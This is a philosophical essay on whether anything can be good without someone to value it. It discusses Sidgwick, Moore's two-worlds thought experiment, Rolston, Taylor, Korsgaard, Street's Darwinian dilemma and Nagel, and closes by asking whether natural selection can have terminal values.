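The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good in itself with no one to value it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he wrote that we can find nothing good unless it relates to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". For example, he thought nobody would consider it rational to make nature beautiful if no one could ever contemplate it. When people call beauty objective, he added, they usually mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from minds.

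Sidgwick knew that people pursue beauty and knowledge as ends. An artist may devote his life to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But Sidgwick expected most people to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that such things are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to happiness or the excellence of human life. In Korsgaard's terms, the artist values beauty as an end, but its goodness is extrinsic.

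G. E. Moore quoted this passage and attacked it in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks us to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains whatever we most admire, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and the sea, all in perfect proportion. The other is one heap of filth. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist, and that we ought to produce it rather than the ugly one if we had the choice.

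Since Sidgwick made a claim about everything good, one exception would refute it. Moore claims little more than that there is one. He admits that we will probably never face such a choice, and he thinks there are always some effects on conscious beings that we ought to put before mere beauty. But he argues that if beauty counts for something when nobody is there, it also adds something when people are there to enjoy it. Suppose two populations get equal pleasure from their scenery, but one is looking at real mountains and the other at a flawless projection over a rubbish tip. Nobody will ever discover the tip, or would mind if they did. Moore has to say that the world with the mountains is better.

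His description excludes only human beings from both worlds, but Sidgwick allowed that the goodness of things might depend on some other kind of consciousness. To test Sidgwick's claim, we have to exclude animals as well.

Moore later gave up this view. In his 1912 book *Ethics*, he thought that nothing seemed intrinsically good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. His change of mind suggests that the intuition is less secure than he first made it sound, though it isn't an argument against the two-worlds example.

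### Does the person imagining the worlds supply the value?

A natural reply to Moore is that his worlds do have someone to value them, the person imagining them. We can't compare the worlds without responding to them, so perhaps the comparison doesn't show what they would be worth if no one responded.

If this is meant to prove that Moore's conclusion is impossible, it fails, because the same reasoning would rule out caves that no one has ever thought of. Nobody can think of such a cave without thinking of it, but such caves exist. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston makes a similar point about nature in general, which is that we look at it with human eyes and brains but can at least partly distinguish what we see from how we are able to see it. Likewise, the mother in Yudkowsky's example wants a living son, not her picture of him.

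The reply is stronger as a doubt about the evidence. When we imagine the beautiful world, we imagine it from somewhere, perhaps a hillside at dusk, and we enjoy the view. We can easily leave spectators out of the story while still being spectators ourselves. Moore even describes the ugly world as containing everything that is most disgusting *to us*. If he had only listed the mass and position of every piece of matter in each world, most readers would have had no idea which to prefer.

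Moore could answer that such a list leaves out the beauty, as a table of air pressures leaves out a tune. But he and Sidgwick disagreed partly about whether any beauty remains when no one can perceive it.

Moore may instead have preferred the beautiful world because he valued it for its own sake, as the old woman wanted her letters to stay together after her death. A person in this world can have a terminal value that concerns a world without minds. J. Baird Callicott explains the value of nature along these lines. According to Benzoni, Callicott thinks that valuers attribute intrinsic value to other creatures, while Rolston thinks those creatures would have it even if humans had never existed. *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness* (Green, 1996) applies Korsgaard's distinctions to environmental philosophy, and they fit Callicott's position well. A forest can be an end for the people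 who value it even though its goodness comes from them.

Moore's example is coherent, but it gives little support to his conclusion. Readers who prefer the beautiful world may have noticed that it is better, or they may only have learned something about their own values.

### Organisms with a good of their own

Rolston has a better case than Moore because he starts from living things rather than scenery. An oak isn't aware of anything, but it draws up water, closes over its wounds and produces bitter chemicals that deter insects. Rolston describes such an organism as defending a value of its own. *Value in nature and the nature of value* (1994) holds that animals value their lives and that plants have vital needs. Rolston doesn't suggest that plants have aims in view. He claims that an oak's genes carry information about how to build and maintain an oak, so the tree can do well or badly by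 a standard that doesn't come from an observer. A rock has no such standard, so nothing has gone wrong if frost splits it in half.

Paul Taylor gave a more careful version in his 1986 book *Respect for Nature*. He called each living thing a "teleological center of life" because its activities tend to keep it alive and enable it to reproduce. It therefore has a good of its own, so we can help or harm it regardless of anyone else's interests. A driver who crushes a tree's roots harms the tree, even if nobody wanted its shade. Machines can look similar, but Taylor thought their goals come from the people who make and use them.

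Taylor treated it as a further claim that a tree's flourishing is good. He held that living things have "inherent worth" and that people ought therefore to give weight to their good. The extra step is necessary. Warm, slightly salty water is good for the bacteria that cause cholera, but it hardly follows that it is good for them to thrive.

Partridge (1986), in *Values in Nature*, argues that there can be no value in a world without awareness, because the concept of value requires an evaluator, a being who is aware of what is at stake and to whom it matters. On this view, a drought that kills an oak doesn't matter to the oak. Rolston can reply that it does matter, in the sense that the oak's life depends on rain, and that feeling is only one way for things to matter. They would then agree about the facts of the oak's life and disagree mainly about whether to use the word "value" for them.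 Those facts are enough for the oak to have needs, just as theories of biological function allow its roots to be *for* something.

Rolston's appeal to biology is less successful. In *Naturalizing values*, he remarks that biologists regularly discover values in nature, since survival value is a key to natural selection. But a biologist who says that thick fur has survival value means only that it helps animals survive. She need not wish them well, just as she need not wish a parasite well to say that its hooks help it survive.

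### Good for someone

Korsgaard now holds that a thing is good only if it is good *for* someone, mainly a human being or another animal. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she argues that goodness is a relation between a thing and a creature, and tries to show that Moore has the order of explanation backwards.

Moore thought that "this is good for her" could mean only that the thing is good in itself and she has it, or that her having it is a good state of affairs. Korsgaard replies that on the first reading, a carrot would be as good for a cat as for a rabbit, since the carrot is the same in both cases. It is good for the rabbit because it meets a rabbit's nutritional needs. On the second reading, we can ask why it is good that a woman has friends. The obvious answer is that friends are good for her, which is the idea Moore was trying to explain.

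This is a good argument against Moore's account of "good for". It is weaker against his two-worlds example, because he could drop that account and still say that some things, such as mountains, are good without being good for anyone. To rule that out, Korsgaard has to show that goodness is the same relation in every case.

Korsgaard tests her view on a harder comparison, between a world of happy people and a world of miserable people, with nobody in common. The happy world isn't better for any particular individual. She accepts that we can't compare the two worlds if we only imagine them, but thinks we can compare them as possible ends of action, by asking which we would create if we could. In her view, a creator of sentient beings has a duty to give them as good a world as possible, whoever they turn out to be, so the happy world is better for "whoever gets created".

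The same reasoning doesn't support Moore's view. Once we exclude animals, neither of his worlds contains anyone to whom a creator could owe anything, so neither world would be better. Many people will still feel that the creator should choose the mountains. Korsgaard would have to treat this as the creator's preference rather than a fact about the worlds.

The view that things must be good for someone differs from the view that someone must value them. In 1791 a young woman, Maria von Herbert, wrote to Kant after a love affair ended. In a second letter she told him that nothing attracted her any more and that she almost found herself superfluous. Langton raises her case in discussing Korsgaard's earlier interpretation of Kant, on which people have worth because they confer worth on the ends they choose. On that interpretation, someone who had stopped valuing anything, including herself, would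 seem to have lost her worth. Korsgaard's later view handles the case better, because food and friends could be good for Maria even while she was indifferent to them.

Plants are harder to place. According to the 2025 manuscript, the good came into existence with life. But in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), Korsgaard holds that final goods, the ends of action, came into existence only when animals evolved. Something is "functionally good" for any object if it helps the object work well, as a clean filter helps an air conditioner. Animals differ because they pursue what is good for them. So water is good for an oak but isn't an end for it. Korsgaard also says that an organism's function exists from its own point of view, which arose as conscious selves evolved. Since an oak presumably has no such point of view, it isn't clear why its function should be any more its own than the air conditioner's.

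### Value as something that evolved

Korsgaard's argument is about what goodness is. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how we could know about goodness if it were independent of us. Her opponents are realists about value, who think that some things are good or bad independently of everything that people value. She points out that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, for example by favouring parents who cared about their children. Realists must then say how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in, and Street thinks that neither possible answer is satisfactory:

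- **There is no relation.** Selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- **Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth.** This is a scientific claim, and it has a simpler rival. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants because the children survived, whether or not it was also true that children are worth caring about.

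The second answer would be reasonable for eyesight. An animal that sees a cliff avoids falling off it, so we have to mention the cliff to explain why seeing it helped. But we can explain why caring for children spread without mentioning an independent fact about their value.

Street concludes that valuing came before value. In her view, nothing was valuable before there was life. Some creatures then began to value certain things, she argues, because creatures that did so tended to survive, not because they had recognised any value already there.

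Her argument is a problem for Moore because his evidence is our reaction to the two worlds. Disgust at filth probably spread because it kept our ancestors away from disease, and a liking for rivers and trees may have led them to water and food. These origins suggest we would prefer the beautiful world even if neither were better, so our preference is poor evidence that one is.

The dilemma does not rule out independent value, since we might be right about it by luck or ignorant of most of it. Some realists reply that value is independent of our beliefs and judgements but not of our feelings. A man's toothache, for example, may be bad even if he thinks he deserves it. This kind of realism is easier to defend against the dilemma, but it makes value depend on creatures that can feel, as Sidgwick did.

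### Would any of this give selection a terminal value?

If Moore was right, a beautiful stone arch carved by wind on a planet that nobody will ever visit would be good in itself. But we wouldn't conclude that the wind had carved it for the sake of beauty. Similarly, a planet full of living things might be good in itself, and natural selection might have produced much of what made it good, but that would not make the result selection's goal. Moore's own claim was that *we* should produce the beautiful world, so even there the people choosing have the goal.

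On Rolston's and Taylor's views, an oak's good belongs to the oak. Selection often promotes the good of organisms, because healthy ones tend to leave more offspring, but it sometimes works against that good. Gene drives, for example, can spread even while they harm their carriers. Rolston also finds value in species, but selection can favour defectors until a whole population dies out. So if there are goods of these kinds in nature, selection does not consistently promote them, and even if it did, they would not be selection's own goods.

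Even if Korsgaard or Street is right, that alone wouldn't settle the matter either. It would show that nothing was good before there were creatures for whom it could be good, or creatures that valued it. But a terminal value doesn't have to be good, as the child's worthless teddy bear shows. Someone could accept either account of goodness and still claim that selection values fitness. That person would have to show that selection can value something, and in Street's history selection only explains how creatures that value things came to exist.

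Thomas Nagel comes closest to connecting goodness with the direction of evolution. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he agrees with Street that realism about value conflicts with the Darwinian account of how our values arose. Because he is more confident of realism, he concludes that the Darwinian account is incomplete. He suggests that nature may have a built-in tendency to produce creatures that can recognise and respond to value. Life would then exist partly because there can be no value without it. Few biologists would accept such a tendency, and Street's argument gives no reason to believe in one unless we are already sure that value is independent of us. Even if Nagel is right, nature's end would be value rather than reproductive success, and natural selection would be at most part of the means.
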